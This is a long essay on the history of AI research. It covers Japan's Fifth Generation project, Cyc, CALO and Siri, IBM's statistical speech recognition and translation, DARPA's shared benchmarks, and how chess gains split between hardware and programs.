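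The special hardware also kept the software from spreading. MITI released ICOT's programs for free, but the larger ones needed a PSI or a PIM. A two-year follow-on project set out to move KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. Hardware was apparently not the only obstacle, since logic programming did not flourish once programmers could use it on common machines. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) quotes the computer scientist Hassan Aït-Kaci on the "relative disinterest" in it after the 1980s and 1990s, which he partly blames on the field's attachment to Prolog's particular way of reasoning.

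A deeper problem with the idea was that faster machines help less with search than one might expect. If each step of a proof offers ten alternatives, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Gallaire expressed a similar reservation in 1992, when he wrote that parallelism could not solve every difficult problem.

Learning was a bigger gap, because running more inferences per second did not reduce the work of writing rules by hand. An ordinary logic program also has no way to treat a fact as doubtful. If a clerk records the wrong parent for Carla, the program will name the wrong grandparent without any sign that the answer may be wrong. Speech and images are full of such uncertainty. Furukawa lists induction, the inference of general rules from examples, among ICOT's research topics, but it was one of many. *The Logic Programming Paradigm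 and Prolog* describes inductive logic programming, a way of learning such rules, as a more recent development.

The planners of 1981 had little reason to choose neural networks, because the method was poorly regarded and data and computing power were scarce. But IBM had a working statistical speech system by 1984, when the project still had most of its money to spend. The argument that the project delayed AI is therefore fairly weak for 1982 and stronger for the later stages.

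### Choosing a direction in advance

ICOT's researchers settled the details of each stage only at the end of the one before, and they replaced Prolog as their main programming language when it proved unsuitable, but they did not reconsider logic programming itself. Bibel and Gallaire both praise this persistence, and Gallaire recommends that a new research centre stick to one technology, especially when little is known about it. ICOT's record partly supports this advice, since an operating system like PIMOS would have been hard to complete if the goals had changed every few years. However, Gallaire had made the same choice at his own laboratory, and although persistence made ICOT better at logic programming, it gave no evidence of whether another approach would have achieved more.

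The planners were right that parallel computing would become important for AI, but they expected a different kind. Warren notes that parallel computers in 1992 mostly did regular, repetitive arithmetic, whereas ICOT's programs followed irregular chains of symbols. Neural networks, which later succeeded where logic had struggled, mainly need regular arithmetic.

MITI could also have looked for outside evidence sooner. At the 1992 workshop, Shapiro proposed grants of about ¥10 million a year for each of some 50 research groups to try ICOT's software on their own problems. The grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, about 7% of the project's 1991 budget. With a smaller scheme in the mid-1980s, MITI might have learned whether anyone outside the project wanted the technology before it paid for the large parallel machines.

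## Cyc and CALO: projects that kept or revived the general aim

Two American projects pursued broad intelligence while most of the field worked on narrow tasks. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that people share, and worked on it until he died in 2023. DARPA funded CALO from 2003 to 2008 to build an office assistant that could learn on the job. The two projects offer some evidence of what might have happened if more researchers had kept to AI's original goal.

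### Lenat's case for writing common sense down

Before Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs that searched for new ideas. Both made interesting discoveries at first and then stopped making them. He concluded that a program can learn only things close to what it already knows, so it needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more.

It is hard to get that knowledge from reading, because writers leave out what everyone knows. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Readers need such facts to make sense of a text. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet", where "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", the grammar stays the same but "its"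 refers to the barn. A program can tell the difference if it knows that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

Lenat therefore planned for people to enter common sense by hand until Cyc had enough knowledge to read, which in 1990 he expected to happen by about 1995. After reading what people had written, Cyc would learn from experiments. Lenat also hoped general knowledge would fix the brittleness of expert systems.

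### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cyc's staff write its knowledge in a logical language, CycL. In standard logical notation, the assertion that people love their children looks like this:

```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

It means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y.

Lenat and Marcus use this assertion to answer a question about someone who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program assumes that the answer is no and looks for a contradiction, roughly as follows:

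| Step | What the program combines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daughters are children, and people love their children | People love their daughters |
| 2 | Step 1 and the situation | This person loves this girl |
| 3 | Anyone who sees an event knows who did what | The person knows that she has taken her first step |
| 4 | A first step is a real accomplishment, and the accomplishments of loved ones make people happy | The person is happy |
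| 5 | Happy people smile | The person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption |

The logic is valid, but most of the premises are only usually true, so Cyc treats the result as an argument rather than a proof and weighs it against any arguments for a different answer. It generally prefers the more specific argument, much as XCON's engine picked the more specialised rule.

Long chains of reasoning are more likely to fail than short ones, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time. Many steps hold more than 99% of the time, but the example shows why a large stock of rules of thumb does not guarantee reliable conclusions.

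Speed was a more immediate problem, and it led Cyc, a project with one of the broadest aims in AI, to depend on a large collection of narrow methods. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question, but Lenat reports that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off in about 2013. By then Cyc relied on specialised reasoners, of which it had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can look up at once whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly, and often wrote another reasoner.

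### Size, money and customers

By 2017 Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It would have needed far more without general rules. For example, the team used the standard biological classification and added one rule that two groups share no members unless one falls within the other. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, this saved writing about 100 million separate statements, such as that a moose is not a mouse.

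Lenat and Marcus put the total effort on Cyc at 2,000 person-years. Liu's *Cyc* gives the cost as $200 million for 30 million rules, or about $7 a rule. Cyc is a better test of persistence than of large-scale funding, because $200 million is a modest sum for forty years. US federal agencies spent more on AI research in 1988 alone, and Japan's Fifth Generation project cost at least $327 million in ten years.

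Cyc's first funding came from MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. In 1995 Lenat's group became a separate company, Cycorp. Its funders included the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. The rest presumably paid for work that customers wanted.

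Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that those customers included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, which wanted help preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies. A doctor can type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart procedure, and the system should explain why it selected each one. These jobs are useful, but expert systems and databases that aren't said to have common sense do similar work.

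### What outsiders could establish

There is little independent evidence about Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, put questions to it in a short session in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its reasoning and knowledge fell short of what had been claimed. *CYC*, a page at the University of New Mexico, adds that Pratt found it impressive as an experiment but somewhat unstable. One short session is limited evidence, and this one took place before most of Cyc's rules existed. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

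This secrecy may have limited Cyc's influence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests this may be because Cyc is a closed system. But Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Guha is hardly neutral, but such by-products are plausible, and LISP was an earlier example.

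Lenat's own prediction is a clearer test. He expected Cyc to learn by reading once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. In 2023, almost forty years after Cyc began, people still checked every assertion before adding it, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc handled language less well than ChatGPT. ChatGPT had learned from text without anyone first writing out common sense for it. Lenat was right that writers leave obvious things unsaid, but a large model can evidently pick up much of this knowledge indirectly. This is strong evidence against his claim that people had to enter it by hand first.

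### What language models might take from Cyc

Lenat and Marcus still thought that language models needed something like Cyc. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its reasoning and revising old conclusions when new information arrives. Their evidence that models lacked these abilities includes a conversation in which ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Mistakes by 2023 chatbots are a poor guide to later models, so their proposals deserve more attention than their examples.

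One proposal is to have Cyc generate millions or billions of obvious statements that people rarely write down, and train language models on them. Another is to have a language model translate English into CycL, which would relieve the shortage of human rule-writers. The Cyc team tried this with GPT-3 on a question about touching a blue object in Paris. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it had the date, rather than a person, touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped Cyc could repair such errors more easily than it could translate English from scratch.

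They have more practical experience with a third idea, using Cyc to explain statistical findings. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. One chain, from a mutation to early osteoporosis, also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in patient records. The paper doesn't report how many links passed such checks. Still, the method reverses Lenat's original order by starting with learning and then using hand-written knowledge to test the results.

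### Why DARPA returned to integrated systems

CALO's sponsors, by contrast, thought that AI had good parts but nobody was putting them together. DARPA had tried to combine them in the 1980s with the Pilot's Associate, an electronic crew member for fighter aircraft. A Lockheed team built five expert systems that could communicate with each other. But when the team joined them, each system followed its own strategy, and they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers responded by adding a shared map of plans and goals, but the program never delivered a working assistant to pilots. DARPA then went back to funding separate technologies.

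Ronald Brachman, who called for integrated systems in 2006, had already acted on the idea as director of DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office from 2002 to 2005. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA’s Impact on AI*, argue that researchers naturally concentrate on their own specialities, so it usually takes a large outside funder to make them combine their work. All three worked on DARPA's AI programs, and DARPA supported the article, so they had reason to stress the agency's importance. But their account of how specialities become separated agrees with Sloman's.

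The result was a program called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). It funded two assistants: CALO, at the California research institute SRI International, and RADAR, which Carnegie Mellon led at first. CALO alone involved more than 400 researchers and was meant to manage email, arrange meetings, prepare documents, and learn new tasks by watching its user and asking questions. This was a much broader aim than configuring computers, though still far short of the full range of human abilities.

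### How the parts fitted together

Each team worked on three levels. Basic researchers developed methods for learning, reasoning, perception and dialogue. Integrators chose the best of these methods and combined them in one assistant. A third group worked with DARPA to adapt the assistant for military commanders.

Learning and reasoning were hard to combine, because learning from examples yields probabilities while ordinary logic treats statements as true or false. Some of the basic research therefore went into methods such as Markov logic networks, which attach a weight to each logical rule. One rule might be that people who write to each other about a project attend its meetings. A single absence would contradict this rule in ordinary logic, but in a Markov logic network it only makes the situation less probable, by an amount that depends on the weight. This gave symbolic programs a way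 to handle uncertain facts, which ICOT's logic programs could not do.

CALO's components shared a knowledge base, and several of them learned at the same time. One might learn which emails were urgent while another learned the topics of meetings. The integrators had to keep the resulting changes to the knowledge base consistent, which is harder than getting programs to exchange messages, as the Lockheed team had discovered.

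DARPA tested the whole CALO assistant every year and could stop the work if it failed. The test measured how much the system improved after a week of learning, so programmers could not pass just by loading it with knowledge beforehand. Brachman, Gunning and Burke admit that preparing for the tests was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but they say the pressure also led to new insights. They give no scores, so it is hard to judge how much CALO learned.

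### From CALO to Siri

Adam Cheyer, the chief architect at SRI, used CALO every day in his own work. He helped create Active Ontologies, a simpler toolkit for joining AI components. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI paid to turn this work into an assistant for the iPhone and set up a company, Siri, Inc., whose technology was based on the toolkit. A few weeks after the company released its app, Steve Jobs persuaded the founders to sell to Apple.

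Cheyer writes that today's personal assistants would not exist without DARPA. He is well informed but partial, as a founder whose career DARPA had helped, and other companies might have built voice assistants once smartphones were common. His account does support a direct link from CALO to Siri, but Siri inherited mainly a toolkit and experienced people, not the full learning assistant. Similarly, the Army's version of a late-1990s DARPA command system kept the shared displays but dropped the heavier knowledge-based components. In both cases, research with a broad aim led to a useful product with a narrower one.

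### Would steady funding have brought general AI sooner?

Soar is a smaller third case. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s as a single architecture for many kinds of thinking. When Soar gets stuck, it searches for a way forward and stores the answer as a new rule, so it doesn't have to repeat the search. Brachman, Gunning and Burke cite a survey that catalogues 84 such architectures.

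None of these projects produced general AI. One could infer that the turn to narrow applications did little to delay it, because those who resisted the turn got no closer. If forty years of work on Cyc and hundreds of researchers on CALO were not enough, more money for the same aim would probably not have brought general AI sooner.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because each project tested a method as well as an aim. Cyc tested hand-written logic. CALO relied on learning, but divided it among specialised components and had only five years. Neither project shows what a general program built around one large learning system might have achieved. More money for Cyc might even have worked against such a program, since Lenat regarded neural networks as an attempt to get a "free lunch". Cyc was also secretive, and a more open project with the same aim could have given other researchers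 more to build on.

The inference is strongest for the 1980s. Most people who had a general aim and the money to pursue it at that time favoured symbolic methods, so Cyc is probably close to what extra funding would have produced. By 2003 learning methods were well established, and a funder with a general aim could choose how much to invest in them.

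## Speech recognition and translation: statistics and shared tests

By the time CALO began in 2003, statistical learning had replaced hand-written rules in speech recognition and was replacing them in machine translation. Both are narrow tasks, and research on them is the strongest evidence that the turn to narrow applications sped AI up. This research is also unusually well documented, because from the late 1980s competing teams ran their systems on the same tests.

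### DARPA's first attempt, 1971–76

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971. According to the National Research Council, he did so against the advice of a committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who thought the goal impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to follow this with another five.

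*Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems that Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. When someone dictated chess moves, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense. Across a range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 45% of words wrong. In 1974 a graduate student, James Baker, demonstrated Dragon, which put all its knowledge into one network of probabilities and searched for the most likely path through it. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower.

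Harpy, first shown in 1976, kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It saved time by following only paths close to the best one so far. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, it got 3% of words wrong and misunderstood 5% of sentences. The program's goal was to misunderstand fewer than 10%.

DARPA nevertheless ended the program without funding the second phase. Nobody had settled at the outset exactly how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers believed that the program had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, one of the advisers, thought it had met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". The doubts had some basis, because Harpy could recognise only sentences that its grammar allowed, and a strict grammar can leave very few of the 1,000 words possible at any point.

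DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. The gap did less damage than it might have because IBM had started its own group in 1972. James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked together on the statistical approach, joined it in the mid-1970s.

### IBM's method

Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM feared its customers would one day need no more computing power, and that someone suggested speech recognition would use a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition group from 1972, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl treated speech as such a message. The speaker thinks of a string of words W, the voice and the microphone distort it into a sound, and the computer has to work out W from that sound.

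The computer should pick the W that is most probable given the sound. Nobody can estimate that probability directly for every possible sentence, but Bayes' rule breaks it into parts:

P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the computer can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(sound | W) × P(W). IBM's researchers called the first factor the acoustic model and the second the language model, and both terms spread to the whole field. Training an acoustic model requires recordings with transcripts, but text alone is enough to train a language model.

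For the acoustic model, IBM used hidden Markov models, which mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had worked out in the 1960s. Such a model represents a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each stage of each sound. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its state or moves on, and it produces one of 200 symbols that describe short stretches of sound. Researchers estimate the probability of each of these events from recordings. The states are "hidden" because the computer receives only the symbols and has to infer which states produced them.

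The group's linguists did not provide a language model. One of them, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The researchers instead followed a suggestion from their colleague John Cocke and estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. Models based on sequences of any fixed length n are called n-gram models.

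### A worked example

A model that uses only one preceding word is enough to show the calculation. Suppose someone dictates a phrase that could be "the form letter" or "the farm letter", and the sound fits "farm" three times as well as "form". The language model comes from a million words of office correspondence, with these invented counts:

| Word or pair | Count |
|---|---|
| the | 50,000 |
| the form | 200 |
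| the farm | 50 |
| form | 1,000 |
| farm | 250 |
| letter | 1,000 |
| form letter | 20 |
| farm letter | 0 |

"Form" follows "the" in 200 of 50,000 cases, or 0.4%. "Letter" follows "form" 2% of the time but never follows "farm", so the simple model gives "the farm letter" a probability of zero. No one could then dictate that phrase, however clearly they spoke.

IBM's remedy, called smoothing, was to mix the estimates from longer sequences with those from shorter ones. Here the model could take 90% of the pair's frequency and add 10% of the single word's frequency. "Letter" makes up 0.1% of all words, so its probability after "farm" becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The same formula gives the other figures:

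| | "the form letter" | "the farm letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model (invented) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Second word after "the" | 0.0037 | 0.000925 |
| "letter" after second word | 0.0181 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The computer chooses "the form letter" because it calculates that phrase to be about 240 times more probable, even though it fits the sound less well. The calculation uses no information about what a form letter is. It will also give the wrong answer whenever someone means a letter about a farm, unless the sound very strongly favours "farm".

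### Text and computing time

Smoothing was essential for trigrams because a vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible trigrams, and IBM's largest collection of text, which had taken years to find, had only about 100 million words. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred*, recall how hard it was to find enough text with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, as did Voice of America broadcasts in simplified English and the million words of children's books that the group paid typists to enter. The group eventually used patents on laser technology.

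The collection of 100 million words came from a federal antitrust case against IBM, which had employed hundreds of people to key in depositions for its defense. A general AI project that needed text to learn from in 1975 would have had the same trouble finding it.

Computing time was the other constraint. In the 1970s, the Bakers' 1,000-word program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence. Accounts disagree about the speed of IBM's 1984 system. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence, whereas Jelinek writes that IBM's array processors, machines built for repetitive arithmetic, achieved "essentially real-time performance". Jelinek led the work and remembers promising this speed to his managers, so his account of 1984 is probably more reliable. Users had to pause between words and train the system to their own voices. Jelinek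 gives no error rate, so the system is hard to compare with Harpy.

Commercial products took longer. The Bakers grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell simpler systems, left in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program for ordinary PCs that had a vocabulary of 23,000 words and let users dictate without pausing between words. By then the basic method was more than twenty years old, and much of the delay was due to desktop computers being too slow to run it.

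### From speech to translation

Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation by 1949, when computers could store very few numbers. In 1966, another committee under Pierce published a sceptical report that cost machine translation research of all kinds much of its funding. Many linguists also rejected statistics on principle. In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) quotes Noam Chomsky's 1969 statement that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and adds that most experts in language processing and AI believed him.

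IBM's group took up translation around 1987, largely because it had found suitable data. Cocke had heard from a stranger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings in computer-readable English and French. Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues began working on the French half of the proceedings while Jelinek was on holiday.

They could reuse the speech formula almost unchanged. To translate a French sentence F, the computer chooses the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). P(E) is a language model of the kind the group already had. It helps the computer avoid clumsy English, so the translation model, P(F | E), can be fairly crude.

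The translation model had no dictionary, so it had to learn which words correspond. The group used the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing the correspondences and re-estimating the probabilities. For example, the data might be just two pairs, "the door" with "la porte" and "the key" with "la clé". At first, each French word is equally likely to come from either English word in its pair. But "la" appears with "the" twice, while "porte" and "clé" appear with it once each. After one round, the estimated chance that "the" produces "la" is 50%, against 25% for "porte". That makes "door" a more likely source of "porte" than "the" is, and after a second round the figures for "the" are 60% and 20%. Further rounds widen the gap. With a few million sentence pairs instead of two, the same procedure can learn much of a dictionary.

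In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of the group's first paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Brown and his colleagues published a fuller version in 1990 and set out the mathematics in 1993. Their system still took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence on a workstation.

By then IBM was in difficulty, and the head of its computer science department called the translation work a luxury. The researchers feared for it until DARPA gave them a three-year contract. Charles Wayne, their DARPA program manager, also insisted that they write up their methods for others. Brown and Mercer, who would have preferred just to push ahead, say they wrote the 1993 paper because of him. Without DARPA, the method might well have stayed inside IBM or ended when Brown and Mercer left for a hedge fund in 1993.

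The statistical work still drew on linguistics. The group added a table of 12,000 French verbs, rules for rearranging questions, and bilingual dictionaries. Jelinek's team also paid for a large collection of English sentences with their grammar marked by hand, because they were sure a grammatical model would beat trigrams. The statistical framework let them test each addition and keep whatever improved the results.

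### The shared tests

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it tried to avoid another quarrel over testing. In autumn 1986 its researchers planned a series of common tests, and the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) ran the first in March 1987. Pallett describes the tests in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. The teams used recordings of people reading questions about naval ships, drawn from 2,800 sentences with a vocabulary of 991 words. The bureau chose the test sentences, held back some recordings for future years and gave every team the same scoring software.

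The main measure was the word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics* defines it as the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "show the ships in port" and the computer prints "show ships in the port", it has deleted "the" before "ships" and inserted "the" before "port". Two errors in five words give a rate of 40%. A program that inserts many words can score above 100%.

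Each team had to report results with and without a simple grammar that listed which words could follow which. The grammar had a perplexity of about 60, so recognising the next word was roughly as hard as choosing between 60 equally likely words. Jelinek's group had invented this measure because they thought DARPA's earlier teams were misjudging the difficulty of their tasks. In October 1987 the best results with the grammar had a word error rate of about 6.5%. A typical poor result without it had only about 20% of the words right, and its error rate was above 150% because extra words also counted as errors. If DARPA had required both scores in 1976, everyone could have seen how much of Harpy's success came from its restricted grammar.

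The organisers also had to learn how to run a fair test. One team's program printed "San Diego" as two words and the official word list had it as one, so they had to agree on a standard spelling. In 1988 they found that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in recordings that teams might use for training, so they drew up a standard training set without those speakers. The speech researcher Melvyn Hunt showed that the scoring program could badly undercount some kinds of error when the output was mostly wrong. A team that claimed an improvement now had to show it on test sentences and scoring software it did not control.

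As programs improved, DARPA moved to harder material. The lowest error rates therefore do not form a single falling line:

| Year | Material | Lowest or best reported word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Read questions about ships, 991 words, with grammar | about 6.5% |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Broadcast news | 13.5% |
| 2022 | Telephone conversations, corrected scoring | below 5% |

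The broadcast figures come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) and show the error rate falling by about a sixth in one year. News broadcasts are much harder to transcribe than read questions about ships, so 13.5% in 1998 was a greater achievement than 6.5% in 1987. It was still well short of human performance. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear, read speech. The last figure comes from tests of commercial systems in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). It is low partly because Faria and colleagues corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules.

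It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tests, because computers were also getting faster and collections of speech larger. The tests probably helped most by spreading the central ideas, hidden Markov models and trigrams, which IBM was already using before the tests began. AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part alongside DARPA's own contractors, and a team that lost one year could copy the winner's method for the next.

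The program also helped create shared data. In 1987 Jelinek visited Jacob Schwartz, the DARPA official who was then cutting money for expert systems, and asked for a large national collection of language data. Schwartz gave the job to Wayne, and the result was the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Jelinek had argued against housing it at IBM because text owners would charge such a rich company too much. A narrow research program thus gave the whole field a resource that no single company had much reason to create.

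### Did yearly scoring narrow the field?

The National Research Council's worry about narrowing had a clear basis in how research works. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995), Hervé Bourlard argued that researchers had tuned the leading systems for so long that almost any really new method would do worse at first. A field that accepts only lower error rates will then reject the methods it needs in the long run. Bourlard described improvements that had at first raised the error rate, in one case to 130%. He repeated the argument in 1996 with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan.

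Kenneth Church, who had helped to revive statistical methods around 1990, made a broader complaint in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011). He writes that he and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table". Twenty years later, they had left little room for anything else. He thought that the field had already solved the easier problems and that its students no longer learned what trigrams could not do. In "the reports that the manager of the factory sent are late", for example, "are" has to agree with "reports", eight words earlier, but a trigram model predicts "are" from only "factory sent".

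The history of neural networks is a test of these criticisms. Researchers tried neural networks for speech recognition around 1990, but the networks became the dominant method only after 2009–2012. If yearly scoring was the main cause of that delay, the tests should have excluded neural networks.

The shared tests did not shut out neural networks. Morgan, one of Bourlard's co-authors, presented a neural system in the proceedings of a DARPA workshop on broadcast news. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, describes this hybrid system, in which a neural network estimated the probabilities of the sounds and a hidden Markov model put them in order. Combining the two let a team replace one part of a standard recogniser without rebuilding the rest. The researchers also studied how the size of the network interacted with the amount of training data. Both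 were much more limited in the 1990s than in 2010, which probably explains most of the delay in adopting neural networks better than the shared tests do. The tests may even have helped eventually, because established groups could not easily dismiss neural networks once they were clearly more accurate.

Bourlard's point still has some merit. A few groups kept working on neural speech recognition, but others may have dropped it, or never started, because they could not risk a bad score, and there is no record of the work they would have done. But the pressure was less strict in practice than on paper. Brown and Mercer admit that they always proposed to DARPA work they had finished the previous year, which guaranteed that they met their goals and left them free to try something new. This is hard to recommend as policy, but it suggests that scoring does less harm when researchers also have time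 for work that isn't scored.

Church's diagnosis held up better than his suggestion that the 2010s might bring a return to theories of grammar and meaning. The field instead moved to neural networks, which handled many long-distance connections by learning from even more data.

### From trigrams to general-purpose language models

Today's general-purpose language models also learn by predicting words from the words around them, usually the next word from those before it. The terms "language model" and "perplexity", which researchers still use, came from Jelinek's group at IBM. The group took the language models it had used for speech and applied them to translation and to a program that corrected typing. One model of English could thus serve several narrow tasks well before anyone thought of it as a route to general AI.

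Translation also connects this narrow work to later AI. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists a machine translation test from 2001 onwards, so translation had the same kind of competition as speech. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word, and measured it against n-gram models by perplexity. By 2013 Google was using n-gram models based on sequences of five words. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, came from Google researchers who tested it on translation in 2017. A design that others soon used much more generally was therefore first tested on a narrow task with good data and an accepted score.

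Other similarities between IBM's trigram models and neural language models are only resemblances. A trigram model is a table of counts, while a neural network has learned weights that let it treat similar words in similar ways, so enlarging a trigram model could not have turned it into a neural network. Claude Shannon had also explored predicting text from its statistics at Bell Laboratories around 1950, before IBM's researchers did. A researcher with no interest in dictation could have started from Shannon's work and arrived at a neural language model, though probably with less text, less money and no agreed way to measure progress.

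IBM's researchers did not foresee where predicting the next word would lead. In 2013 Brown still doubted that a brute-force model using the previous 19 words would work, even with billions of documents. He was right about models based on tables of counts, and his group had seen why decades earlier. An oil company, unwilling to hand over whole documents, had given them a sorted list of every 11-word sequence in its files. Almost every sequence was unique, so the researchers could reassemble the original text by matching the overlaps. But a sequence that occurs only once provides almost no evidence about which word usually comes next. To use longer contexts, a model had to learn from similar but not identical sentences, which required neural networks.

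## Computer chess: separating faster machines from better programs

Speech researchers moved to harder recordings as their programs improved, so it is hard to tell from their error rates how much of the progress came from faster computers. The effects of faster computers and better programs are easier to separate in chess, even compared with vision and language, where researchers have also measured algorithmic progress. The rules of chess stay the same, players have had numerical ratings for decades, and many old programs still run, so anyone can play them against new ones on the same machine.

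Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which only the difference between two players matters. A player who is D points ahead can expect this score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points is worth about 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

### How a program chooses a move

A conventional chess program builds a game tree of its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on. A player has about 38 legal moves at each turn, so the tree grows too fast to follow to the end of the game. The program stops at some depth and scores each position there with an evaluation function, which might count 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and adjust for factors such as the safety of the king. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows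 replies that lead to scores of +3 or −5, and move B allows replies that lead to +1 or 0. The opponent would hold the program to −5 after A but only to 0 after B, so the program plays B. If it searches B first, it can reject A once it finds the −5, without checking A's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search much deeper in the same time.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building chess machines at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s and continued at IBM, where he, Murray Campbell and Joe Hoane developed Deep Blue. It combined 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chips that generated moves and evaluated positions in hardware. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, according to Hsu's *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). The whole machine examined about 200 million per second, well below the chips' combined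 capacity of about a billion, presumably because it is hard to keep 480 chips usefully busy on one search. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997.

BYTE magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* reports that a leading PC program of the time examined 15,000 to 20,000 positions per second. Deep Blue was at least 10,000 times faster, which suggests that it won because of its hardware. Hsu expected hardware to make PCs as strong, and thought that a redesigned chip, made with a newer process and searching 30 million positions per second, might let one beat the champion. PCs did reach that strength, but much of their improvement came from better programs.

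### How large was the hardware share?

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She attributes roughly half of this to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy. In experiments in the 1970s, copies of the program Belle played each other at different search depths. Each extra level of depth required about six times the speed and added around 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. Later rating lists suggest that doubling processor speed adds only about 0 to 30 points, although the figure cited on chess forums is 60. If speeds doubled every two years, faster hardware would explain 30 of the 50 points a year at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 at 30 points per doubling.

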